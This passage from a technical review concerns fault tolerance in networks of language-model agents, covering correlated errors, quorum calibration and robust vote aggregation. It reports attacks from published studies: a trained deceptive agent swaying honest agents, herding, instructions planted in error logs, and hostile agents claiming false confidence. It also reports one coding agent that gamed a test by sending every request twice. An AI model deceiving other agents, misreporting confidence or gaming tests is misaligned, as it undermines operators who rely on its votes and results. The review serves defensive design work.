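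Programs are a fairly favourable case because each has a precise specification. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judgements closer to those of a reviewing agent. Nine models from seven developers decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

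Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As k grows, it approaches 1/0.39, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would equal three independent ones. These figures may be too low for clear-cut decisions, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

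Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If they had all endorsed the same invalid decision each time, e would be nine at a permitted risk of 5%, and no quorum could work. Nine is an upper estimate, because judges that are all wrong may choose different wrong answers.

Models often choose the same wrong answer even when there are several to choose from. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in that study and in Kohli's three tests.

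| Test | Models voting | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier explanation of an event (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because an operator may not know in advance which model will do best. Relying on one model also gives an attacker a single target. These results undermine the claim that a panel is more accurate than its best member, but an operator still needs several agents when one of them may be hostile.

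Asking the same model repeatedly is no substitute for independent voters. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times and tried five ways of combining up to 125 answers. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer, though each question set had only 35 to 100 questions. In another test, the models saw 32 random characters and had to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models share response habits as well as mistaken beliefs.

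Some results are more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model generated 12 candidate answers to each question, and agreement with other models determined which to keep. On one of seven benchmarks, this method was 56.7% accurate, compared with 36.7% for choosing the model's own most common answer. On several others, the gain was under three percentage points. The study attributes the benefit to differences between the models' errors, but it too finds that the models share some errors that consensus cannot remove.

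### How far mixing providers helps

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, offer a way to estimate the benefit of mixing models. They treat each model's tendency to err on a question as the sum of a shared part, such as the question's difficulty, and a part of its own. Adding models averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part. If every model has the same error rate and every pair the same correlation ρ, then even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, cannot bring the error rate below

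Φ(Φ⁻¹(error rate) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here ρ describes the underlying tendency to err, so its values tend to be higher than correlations between the errors themselves, such as Kohli's.

On a set of medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models of different families. For models that each err 10% of the time, the formula gives an error floor of about 6.9% at a correlation of 0.75 and about 2.8% at 0.45. In theory, then, mixing families cuts the error floor by more than half.

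The practical gain on those questions was much smaller. The best mixed group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, most of which came from OpenAI, and about 17% for the most accurate model alone. One reason is that models from other families are often weaker and add errors of their own. A selection method designed mainly to avoid overlap added several weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

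The coding experiments also suggest that diversity helps only partly. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. When both programs came from the same coding tool, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when they came from different tools. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. Giving copies of one model different roles or instructions is therefore probably a weak form of diversity.

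Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest data set covers 349 models, found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but those errors may be more alike, and e depends on both the frequency of errors and their similarity.

Mixing providers also doesn't protect against a poisoned log that every agent reads. He and Yu's protocol makes such sharing unavoidable because it gives every agent the same package of evidence, so that all the votes refer to the same question. Diversity also means that some agents may lack the tools or knowledge to judge a proposal, which raises u, and that more outside companies see the network's sensitive data.

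### Measuring the budgets

Because labels such as "five providers" do not establish independence, He and Yu propose measuring e and u in advance with the following calibration procedure.

1. The operator defines the type of task and fixes each agent's model, prompt, tools and data sources.
2. The operator collects valid and invalid proposals whose status is known from executable tests, policy checkers or documented expert review. The sample must be final before anyone sees the agents' votes.
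3. For each invalid proposal, the operator counts the honest agents that endorse it. For each valid one, the operator counts the unusable votes.
4. The operator sets e and u from upper confidence limits on these counts, not from averages, and looks for a quorum that meets all three conditions.
5. The operator signs the results together with the agents' exact configuration and an expiry date.

The confidence limits matter because large joint failures are rare. Suppose an operator tests 500 randomly drawn invalid proposals, and no more than three agents endorse any one of them. The 95% upper limit on the chance that four or more agents endorse the same invalid proposal is then about 0.6%, which is low enough to set e at three if the permitted risk is 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the operator would need about three million proposals without such a failure.

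He and Yu suggest that calibration results should normally expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, data source or tool changes. Because a provider may update a model without notice, they also recommend continuously running a standard set of test tasks to detect changes in behaviour. Once the results expire, the network either refers decisions to people or raises the quorum to N − f. In the ten-agent example, that quorum is nine votes, two more than liveness allows, so the network may reject many valid proposals until somebody repeats the calibration.

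The paper is theoretical and does not measure e or u in a deployed network. Its one numerical comparison uses invented figures for two groups of seven agents, each with f = 1. The group of seven copies of one model has e = 5 and u = 2, and no quorum size works. The group drawn from three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. The example shows how diversity would help if it lowered e that much, but it provides no evidence that diversity does so.

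### When an attacker chooses the task

Calibration on randomly drawn tasks estimates how often the agents fail together in ordinary use, but an attacker who can submit proposals can choose them deliberately. Suppose all the agents wrongly approve one type of firewall rule that makes up one in a thousand invalid proposals. A calibration with 500 invalid proposals has a 61% chance of including no example of it. An attacker who discovers the weakness can submit that type of rule every time, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use becomes certain. If the agents use publicly available models, the attacker can search for such cases without alerting the network.

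He and Yu acknowledge that an average over ordinary tasks gives no guarantee in this situation. The conditions for validity and liveness would need values of e and u that hold for every task the attacker could submit, and random sampling can't establish such values. Alternatively, the operator can include in f every agent the attacker might influence. If seven of the ten agents share a model and an attacker may know how to manipulate it, f becomes seven, but a network of ten can tolerate only three.

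He and Yu also recommend testing the agents with poisoned evidence, injected instructions, ambiguous policies and traps designed for one family of models. Such tests can show that e is too low but not that it is high enough, because the attacker may know a trap that the testers did not think of. The network can limit its exposure by passing proposals of types it has not calibrated to a person instead of voting on them. This does not help if the dangerous proposal looks routine, as a firewall rule may.

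## Deciding whether language models or fixed code run the protocol

The quorum rules assume that honest agents follow the protocol exactly, signing one vote per proposal, counting the others' votes correctly and acting only on a full quorum. A designer can leave this to the language models by describing the rules in their prompts and letting the agents negotiate until they agree. Alternatively, the models can only judge proposals, while ordinary software signs and counts the votes and carries out the result. For the firewall rule, the first design is a group chat in which A, B and C discuss the change until one announces a decision. In the second, each model returns "approve" or "reject" with a reason, and the software does the rest.

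*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents because these agents, unlike classical replicas, are neither deterministic nor checkable. This is a good objection to having language models run the protocol, but it is much weaker when fixed code runs it, because the code is deterministic and the model's unpredictability affects only how it votes.

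### What happens when models negotiate

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested the first design on a very easy task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group must settle on one of the honest agents' starting numbers. No agent benefits from any particular result. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, and it fails if they haven't done so after 50 rounds.

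Of 600 runs without any Byzantine agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. When the prompt mentioned that traitors might be present, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% and agreement took about twice as long, although there were no traitors.

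A simple program that has each agent adopt the lowest number on the list would succeed every time. All the agents see the same list, so the group would reach valid agreement after a single exchange.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running the 14B model. Even one made the success rate collapse. The honest agents usually ran out of rounds and rarely settled on an invalid result, so the attack damaged liveness. With four Byzantine agents, the stopping rule was part of the problem. It required votes from two thirds of the 12 agents, so all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

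These results come from two small models of one family and a single attack strategy. The traitors also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not equivocate. A real attacker could do more damage.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. With two Byzantine agents among 17, well within the 3f + 1 rule, success rates ranged from 0% to 80% across settings, with only ten runs per setting. Allowing more rounds did not reliably help. Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of fixed code that discarded the highest and lowest numbers before each model saw the rest. When the code removed as many numbers from each end as there were Byzantine agents, success rose to about 100%. It still worked when it allowed for six Byzantine agents and there were only four, two or none. But the Byzantine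 agents' prompts did not mention the code, and these agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the code removes numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the range of the honest agents' numbers could evade it.

Stronger models are better at reaching agreement. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had groups of 50 agents choose between two equally good options. One agent at a time saw all the others' current choices and chose again. Groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while groups running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The largest group that could agree had about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, so current ones probably reach agreement more often on tasks this simple.

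The capable models agreed because they followed the majority. Let m be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The chance that the next agent chooses the first option is then roughly

½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 3.75, a value that reproduces how quickly the GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed, a lead of 60% to 40% gives the next agent an 82% chance of joining the larger side. Each agent that joins makes the next one likelier to do the same. There were no traitors in these simulations, but an attacker who can create an early lead could exploit this behaviour.

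The group may also settle on something its members would reject individually. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that seeing a majority opinion could override the preference a group of agents would otherwise show. The effect depended on the model and the question. One pair of opinions produced this effect in another model's agents but not in agents running Llama 3.1 8B.

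### Capture by persuasion

Suppose an attacker controls ten of 100 agents and the quorum is 67. Ten agents are too few to block, split or dictate. But if they persuade 57 honest agents that the firewall rule is safe, the proposal gets its 67 votes. No agent has signed twice, and the certificate passes every check. This is capture by persuasion, in which a minority reaches a quorum by swaying honest voters. In He and Yu's terms, the attacker has raised e, the number of honest agents that endorse the same invalid decision. An operator who measured e while the agents voted in isolation would not have predicted this increase.

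Researchers first noticed the problem in debates, where agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *MAD-Spear* (2025) identified conformity to the majority as the weakness and noted that conformity tends to grow with the number of rounds. According to Berdoz and colleagues, *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) found that a single deceptive agent was enough to cancel the benefit of combining several models' outputs.

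In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to mislead a group. When it joined three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, the honest agents' accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 69% to 25%. In a game where the honest agents had to agree on a position, their success rate fell from 46% to 14%. Four agents with one traitor satisfy the 3f + 1 rule. In the exam test, only the three honest agents voted on the answer, so the traitor lowered their accuracy without having a vote. A language model that monitored the discussions flagged only 13% of the discussions. Retraining the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed its effect, although an attacker might be able to train a new persuader against the retrained agents.

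Other tests have found honest agents much harder to sway. In *MADBench* (2026), three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer, but honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it at most 3.26% of the time. The attack still changed the group's final answer in 28.3% of cases, because the colluding agents were a majority. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), by contrast, agents running Qwen3-8B gave up a correct minority view for an incorrect majority one in 22.5% to 51.4% of cases during ordinary debate, depending on the question set. A training method designed to prevent this cut the range to 12.5% to 18.3%. The rates evidently depend heavily on the model, the questions and the attacker's skill, so an operator can't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment.

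An attacker may not need arguments if agents can see how others have voted. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 168,480 agents running 13 models. Each agent picked four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents judged independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had. The agents that saw these counts acted one after another in separate groups of 720, so the researchers could compare how the same songs fared across groups.

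When the list put the most recommended songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved closer to independent taste over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the AI agents showed no consistent correction. Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real songs and chose which to download. The experiment with agents also had no attacker and no right answer. Still, 30 agents are only about 4% of a group of 720, far below any threshold in the quorum rules.

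Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used a task closer to the firewall example. Twelve agents met repeatedly in pairs to decide whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it, and each remembered its last five encounters. Some agents then became attackers that always dismissed. On one ambiguous alert, this raised the honest agents' rate of dismissal by 21 percentage points when they saw only each other's choices. When honest agents also saw each other's reasons, the rate hardly changed. With six attackers, visible reasons only delayed the shift to dismissal. In one set of runs, at least three quarters of the honest agents settled on dismissal within 60 rounds, though none had done so within 20.

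Magistrali and Shani found that tests of individual agents predicted the group's behaviour poorly. An isolated agent judged two alerts almost identically, but a group of twelve behaved clearly differently in response to them. Using records of the group's normal operation, they predicted the dismissal rate under three strengths of attack to within one percentage point. After they removed or replaced the attackers, average behaviour returned to near its earlier level. The experiments used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and some of the conformity came from the prompt, which rewarded agents for matching their partners.

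Adding honest agents is a weak defence against herding. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that when each agent attends to only a few others, the effective number of independent opinions stays below a fixed limit no matter how many agents join. Shared model errors limit a panel similarly, but even agents with entirely different models could lose their independence by talking to each other.

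The simplest protection is to have agents vote before they see each other's views. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that Choi and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and independent answering when both used the same method of combining answers. Discussion may be worth the risk when each agent holds different evidence, but it does not seem necessary when they all read the same file.

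### One host or several nodes

If software counts the votes, somebody has to run it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from federated systems, in which several organisations accept common rules but none controls the whole. One central host may be enough when a single organisation governs every agent, but in a federated system every other organisation has to trust whichever one runs the host.

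Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested what happens when that trust is misplaced. Ten agents running a Grok model lived in a simulated town whose rules forbade punching, intimidation, robbery and arson. Three agents belonged to organisation A, three to B and four to C. In the central version, C ran the only program that checked actions, kept the only log and judged all reports of misconduct. In the distributed version, each organisation ran its own node, a computer that checked every signed action against the rules. An agent's action took effect only if the other two organisations' nodes accepted it. A report of misconduct succeeded only if the nodes of organisations other than the accused's could find the offence in the shared record.

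When C was honest, both versions prevented every violation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then made C's program cheat by letting violations by C's own agents through, deleting them from the log and filing false reports against agents of A and B. The table gives the totals for five runs of each version.

| | Central host run by C | One node per organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that took effect | 71 | 0 |
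| False reports upheld | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

The central host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints. In the setup with separate nodes, C's node approved its own agents' forbidden actions 79 times, but A and B refused each one.

The consent rule sets the fault budget, which differs between approving actions and convicting agents. A forbidden action by one of C's agents needs approval from both A and B, so either can stop it. But B and C could together convict an innocent agent of A, because A's node takes no part in that decision. Three organisations can therefore tolerate only one dishonest member for safety. They can tolerate no faults for liveness, since any organisation can halt the others' actions by going offline or refusing consent. To keep working with one organisation silent or hostile, a network with unpredictable delays would need at least four organisations and a quorum of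 three.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros in the table result from the design. They scripted the cheating themselves, and nobody attacked the protocol, the rules or the program that ran the town. The rules covered only which tool an agent used, so the nodes would not have stopped an agent from misleading others in a permitted message. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol, and all three designed its system of rules. They disclosed this, registered the studies in advance and published the data.

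The experiment did not script how the agents reacted to the cheating, and their reactions strengthen the case for fixed code. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the agents of A and B to stop reporting violations once their complaints had no effect, but those agents filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. No agent proposed removing a member of C, although the rules allowed it. Signatures protect a network only if some program acts on them. In an earlier experiment in the series, the software signed every action but refused none, and violations did not clearly fall.

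### Fixed code has flaws too

Even published, expert-reviewed protocols can contain serious errors. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) used an AI coding agent to design a new protocol and to translate existing ones into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The work exposed four previously unreported flaws, two in EPaxos Revisited and two in Bodega. Both protocols are designed to survive crashes, not Byzantine members, but the flaws can occur without an attacker.

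In one case, a client that receives no reply in time resends its request under a new identifier, and Bodega's software may then execute it twice. In the access-rights network, such a flaw could undo a revocation. The agents might execute a grant but reply late. Somebody then revokes the access, and the client, still waiting, resends the grant. The agents treat it as a new request and restore the access. They all agree on the order of events, so a check for conflicting records would not detect the error. The two flaws in EPaxos Revisited are more direct, since they allow replicas to execute conflicting commands in opposite orders.

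Byzantine protocols have similar problems. Burgelin and colleagues cite Agora, a system of AI agents that inspected the code of four protocols and reported 15 new defects. Two of the four, HotStuff and Bullshark, are Byzantine fault-tolerant. If all the nodes run the same program, a defect in it can make them fail together. No quorum size prevents this kind of failure, called a common-mode failure. Attackers can use tools like Agora to search for such defects.

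Formal verification, which proves that a protocol has a stated property in every possible run, can find errors that tests miss. But the proofs by Burgelin and colleagues cover only safety (which includes agreement), not liveness. They also apply to a mathematical model of the protocol, so a person has to check that the running code matches it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a review of more than 20 verified protocols, found the same two gaps across the field and noted that verification still works only for small networks.

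Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for skipping verification. Burgelin and colleagues estimate that designing, testing and verifying their new protocol took about 24 hours and $199 of model use, excluding the experts' own work. The experts were necessary, since at one point the coding agent reduced its measured delays by sending every request twice, which exploited the way the test simulated a network.

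Verification is most valuable before deployment. *IsabeLLM* (2026) points out that patching a blockchain's consensus protocol requires a fork. A company that runs all its own nodes can replace the code more easily, but a patch does not reverse what the agents have already done.

Despite these flaws, fixed code is the better choice to run the protocol. Engineers can reproduce a bug in the code, fix it and check that the fix works. A group of language models given the same prompt may agree in one run and stall in the next.

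### Dividing the work

The evidence favours giving the models as little of the protocol as possible. A vote on the firewall rule could go as follows.

1. Fixed code rejects the proposal if it breaks a hard rule. Otherwise, the code freezes the text and sends every agent the same version and evidence.
2. Each model examines the proposal without seeing any other agent's opinion, then returns "approve", "reject" or "abstain", with a reason.
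3. A separate program, which holds the agent's signing key, signs that vote. It refuses to sign a second vote on the same proposal, whatever the model asks for.
4. The agents first exchange sealed votes, each a fingerprint of the vote combined with a secret random number. They reveal the votes and the numbers only after the deadline for sealed votes, so nobody can copy an early vote or change their own.
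5. Fixed code counts the votes and executes the change only if it has a certificate. If there is no quorum, it takes no action and refers the proposal to a person.

The third step prevents instructions planted in an error log from making an agent equivocate, so the operator can count that agent in e instead of f. An attacker who takes over the whole machine can still sign anything with the key, so agents on such machines belong in f.

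If the agents need to discuss a proposal, they can cast a sealed vote before the discussion and another after it. Suppose 40 of 100 agents approve the firewall rule in the first vote and 70 approve it in the second. The second vote meets the quorum of 67, but only because 30 agents switched. A person should find out what persuaded them before the change takes effect. It might be new evidence that anyone can check, or merely one agent's confident argument.

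Other signs of persuasion take longer to appear. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that neutral agents adopted the wording of a persistent biased minority even more than its opinions. If agents' reasons begin to sound like those of one member, the operator should compare the agents' votes with those of copies that have not read the discussion. The operator can also replay old cases with a different agent speaking first to check whether the speaking order determines the results.

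These tests should use the group size the operator plans to deploy. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment in which each agent saw part of a hidden flag and the group had to name the country. In one run, a group of 16 agreed on the right answer, while a group of 64 split between two answers.

The clearest sign of a failure in the fixed code is that two honest nodes have processed the same certified requests but hold different records. Another sign is a request that takes effect twice. If one agent has signed two conflicting votes, either an attacker has its key or the signing program doesn't enforce its limit. In both cases, the operator should stop that agent from voting until an engineer has found the cause.

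## Combining the agents' answers when some are hostile

A vote on the firewall rule needs only a count of approvals. But if ten agents investigate the database connection problem and each proposes a different repair, the network must choose one or combine several. A hostile agent can then interfere in new ways, by submitting a bad repair, rating an accomplice's highly or rating a good one poorly.

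### One leader proposes

The simplest method is for a leader to propose an answer and the others to vote on it. BlockAgents (2024) was an early system of language models that worked this way. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes it as having some agents that write answers and others that evaluate them. The first evaluator to produce a valid block (a batch of assessments ready to be recorded on a blockchain) becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the block for a fixed number of rounds, and if a majority has not accepted it by then, the process restarts with a new leader.

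Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace equal votes with weighted ones in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*.

1. The agent that receives the user's question becomes the leader and sends the others the question with its own answer.
2. Each follower writes an answer too. It votes yes unless it judges its own answer to be better than the leader's.
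3. The leader adds up the weights of the yes votes, including its own. If they exceed two thirds of the total, it sends the followers a signed proof.
4. The followers check the proof and confirm. Once the confirmations also exceed two thirds of the weight, the answer goes on record.

An agent's weight is αA + βB, where A is its share of all the agents' quality scores, B is its share of their trust scores, and α and β add up to one. The leader assigns these weights. With ten equally weighted agents, an answer needs seven votes, but a hostile leader that gave itself and two accomplices 70% of the weight could approve any answer with just their three votes. Luo and colleagues' proof of agreement assumes that hostile agents hold no more than their proportional share of the weight, an assumption such a leader would violate.

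The tests do not settle how well the scheme resists attack. In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured security as the chance that a proposal reaches the two-thirds threshold, so a hostile answer that passed would count as a success. They drew the trust scores from a probability distribution instead of measuring them. In a separate test, 15 volunteers rated driving instructions for 20 traffic accidents. The four models' combined instructions averaged 92 points out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for each model alone, but none of the models was hostile.

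A hostile leader can also waste time by staying silent or proposing an answer that nobody accepts. Luo and colleagues give the chance of success within k attempts as

1 − (f / (3f + 1))^k

If each leader is drawn independently at random and three of ten agents are hostile, the chance of three hostile leaders in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. An attacker who knows the order of succession can guarantee this outcome by capturing the next three agents in line. If the network waits one minute for the first leader and doubles the wait after each failure, those three leaders delay the decision by 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 minutes. If a system like BlockAgents allowed three debate rounds per leader, they would also waste nine rounds of language model calls.

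Even an honest leader may win with a mediocre answer. Jo and Park give an example with seven agents in which the leader has the fourth-best answer. The three agents with worse answers vote for it, and the leader's own vote gives it a majority. A two-thirds quorum would require five votes, so the leader would need at least the third-best answer.

### Many answers, scored in parallel

Jo and Park's own system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question at the same time, without seeing each other's work. Evaluator agents then give every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. They exchange these scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents an evaluator from sending different scores to different evaluators. Each evaluator combines the scores with the same formula and selects the answer with the highest result.

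The formula is the geometric median, which treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. A single evaluator could move an average any distance by submitting extreme enough scores, but hostile evaluators can move the geometric median only a limited distance as long as most evaluators are honest. The design assumes that messages arrive on time and that hostile agents are a minority of both the workers and the evaluators.

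On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. This comparison favours DecentLLMs, because Jo and Park did not run the two voting systems and instead assumed that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass. The speed comparison also assumes the worst case for the leader-based systems, with all the hostile agents leading first. DecentLLMs needed about 221 seconds however many agents were hostile, while the delay in the leader-based systems grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents.

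Jo and Park also tested how many hostile evaluators the system could tolerate on one question. Eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, and the hostile ones gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators. With seven, it chose the bad answer, although eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

A bare majority of honest evaluators may not be enough, because every score pulls the geometric median towards itself with equal force, whatever its distance. Seven identical hostile scores all pull in the same direction, whereas the pulls of eight honest evaluators who disagree about details partly cancel out. The attack was also easy to recognise, because the bad answer contained advertisements and altered numbers, and no honest evaluator gave it more than 39 points out of 100. A more plausible bad answer would probably need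 the support of fewer hostile evaluators. Even without much help from attackers, the evaluators ranked one wrong answer above two correct ones.

### Trusting the most confident agent

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, whose pilot used weaker models as traitors, proposes a protocol called CP-WBFT that relies on the agents' confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The network then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

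The protocol can measure confidence with either of two probes. With the prompt-level probe, the model outputs a confidence score from zero to one along with its answer. The hidden-level probe averages the model's internal activations over the words of the answer. A simple classifier, trained on answers known to be right or wrong, then converts that average into a confidence score. In separate tests, the best classifiers were right about 85% of the time on mathematics and 93% to 95% of the time on safety questions.

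*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports good results with six of seven agents faulty. When every agent could communicate with every other, the hidden-level probe raised the agents' average accuracy from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. The less reliable prompt-level probe raised accuracy from 70% to 90% in mathematics, but only from 26% to 30% on safety. When all messages passed through one faulty agent, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 17% to 4%.

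These results are consistent with the one-third limit, which concerns a harder problem. A general cannot deduce which order the commander sent and must rely on what the others tell him, whereas an agent can solve a mathematics problem alone and recognise a good solution when it sees one. The faults were also milder, because the weaker models tried to answer correctly and often did. An initial accuracy of 70% means that 4.9 of the seven agents were right on average, including at least 3.9 of the six faulty ones. In the hidden-level test, the ten questions in each set were chosen to separate the two models, and the main task was to pick out the one agent that was right.

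The guarantee is also different. Once traitors exceed the one-third limit, every protocol is vulnerable to some attack, but a particular attack may still fail. Anand and Pappas make the same point about their number filter, which kept working beyond the limit.

A stronger attack on CP-WBFT is to lie about confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that CP-WBFT trusts agents to report their confidence honestly. Suppose six honest agents reject a repair with a confidence of 0.9, and one hostile agent approves it with a confidence of 1.0. If all seven can communicate with each other, the six adopt the hostile agent's answer in the first stage, and the network approves the repair. Under the ordinary quorum rules, an attacker would need to control five of the seven agents to dictate that result.

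Lee and colleagues tested this attack on 100 mathematics problems, with four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile agent that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The strong agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%, depending on which agents could communicate. In a harder competition test with three hostile agents, the accuracy of four agents running GPT-5.6-sol fell from 100% to 10%.

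The objection applies fully to the prompt-level probe, since a hostile agent can write any number it likes. Whether it applies to the hidden-level probe depends on who runs the model. If each agent runs on its owner's machine and sends only the resulting score, the owner can replace the score with 1.0. If a trusted operator runs all the models and reads their activations directly, an agent can't simply misreport the result. Lee and colleagues' attack on self-reported confidence does not test this arrangement. Even under this arrangement, an attacker who trained one of the models could try to make its false answers produce confident activations. An agent misled by a poisoned error log may also be sincerely confident and wrong. The probe also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models unless their providers cooperate.

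### Discarding extreme numbers

When answers are numbers, the network can limit a lying agent's influence without relying on how confident each agent says it is. Suppose five agents estimate how many extra database connections a service needs. One agent's estimate is 10, and its neighbours report 9, 11, 12 and 100. The mean is 28.4, but it would be 10.5 without the report of 100.

A rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) works as follows, with F as the number of hostile neighbours an agent should be able to tolerate.

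1. The agent collects its neighbours' numbers and compares them with its own.
2. It discards the F largest numbers above its own and the F smallest below it. If there are fewer than F on one side, it discards all of them.
3. It averages what remains with its own number, adopts the result and repeats the process in the next round.

With F = 1, the agent discards 100 and 9 and averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. If the neighbour that reported 100 is hostile, it could move the result anywhere from 10 to 11 by sending a different number, but not outside that range. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) states the general guarantee that, under the right conditions, the honest agents converge on a number between their lowest and highest starting values, though this will be a poor estimate if all their starting values were poor.

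The conditions concern which agents can communicate. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that agents can fail to agree even when each has many connections. Suppose 100 agents form two groups of 50, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. The first group starts with the number 10 and the second with 20. With F = 1, every agent discards the only number it receives from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even though no agent is hostile.

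A network is r-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. W-MSR works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F hostile neighbours. The two groups of 50 fail this test for F = 1 because each agent has only one neighbour outside its group, and at least one agent would need three. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) notes that W-MSR fails on some 2F-robust networks, so a designer can't safely lower the general requirement by even one.

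*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that checking whether an existing network meets the condition is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network. It is easier to build a network that meets the condition from the start. To build a 3-robust network, Lee and colleagues start with five agents that all communicate with each other, then connect every other agent to any three of them. A network of 100 agents built this way has 295 links, compared with 4,950 if every pair communicates. But this design makes the five central agents obvious targets. An attacker who captures two of them gives the other three two hostile neighbours each, which breaks the guarantee for F = 1.

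Filtering is also less useful when the agents can already reach agreement without it. Anand and Pappas tested language models on a densely connected network that met the theoretical condition for up to four Byzantine agents. The models usually agreed without a filter, and adding one made little difference.

### Discarding text the receiver distrusts

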